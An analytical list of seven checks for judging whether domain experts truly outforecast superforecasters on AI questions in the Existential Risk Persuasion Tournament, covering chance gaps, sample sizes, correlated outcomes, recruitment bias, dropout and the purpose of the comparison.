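1. Look at the gap on all the questions before looking at any subset. In the XPT there was no significant gap overall. The institute drew attention to the AI questions because their results were surprising, and in a tournament on several subjects, one subject is likely to show a sizeable gap by luck. The AI lead is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test on later questions than as a finding.

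2. Find out who answered the questions behind the gap, and how the researchers resolved and scored them. XPT participants could skip questions, and only 32 of the 80 experts were AI experts, so the experts' figure for a given benchmark may rest on a couple of dozen people. Test scores and Olympiad medals are at least easier to verify than Clay's approval of a proof.

3. Count the trends behind the outcomes. The four AI results come close to being a single test, which the experts passed less badly than the superforecasters.

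4. Search for outcomes on which the winning group's general outlook would have hurt it. The XPT's experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters, which helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen and carbon capture. This is the pattern that a general outlook would produce, and it weakens the case for special knowledge.

5. Work out how lopsided recruitment would have to be to create the gap, then compare that with imbalances that someone has measured. For the XPT the answer was a factor of about eight, against 2.4 for EA ties in LEAP. Some of the lead could easily come from recruitment, but probably not the whole of it.

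6. Ask which group worked harder and which lost more people, and in which direction each difference would push the result. The superforecasters probably did more work, so with equal effort the experts might have led on AI by even more. Dropout could have pushed either way. Until the organisers publish scores for the first-round forecasts, a reader should allow for some distortion from it.

7. Decide what the gap is for. An official who wants to know how AI will do on next year's tests has a modest reason to give the experts' forecasts more weight, whatever caused their lead in 2022, although the two groups' medians are now so close that it may make little difference. A researcher who wants to know whether expertise *causes* accuracy has learned very little from the XPT so far. More of its questions resolve in 2030, among them whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial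 general intelligence exists. The experts gave that 9% and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would be a fifth win for the experts on much the same trend, and should add little to anyone's confidence in their skill.
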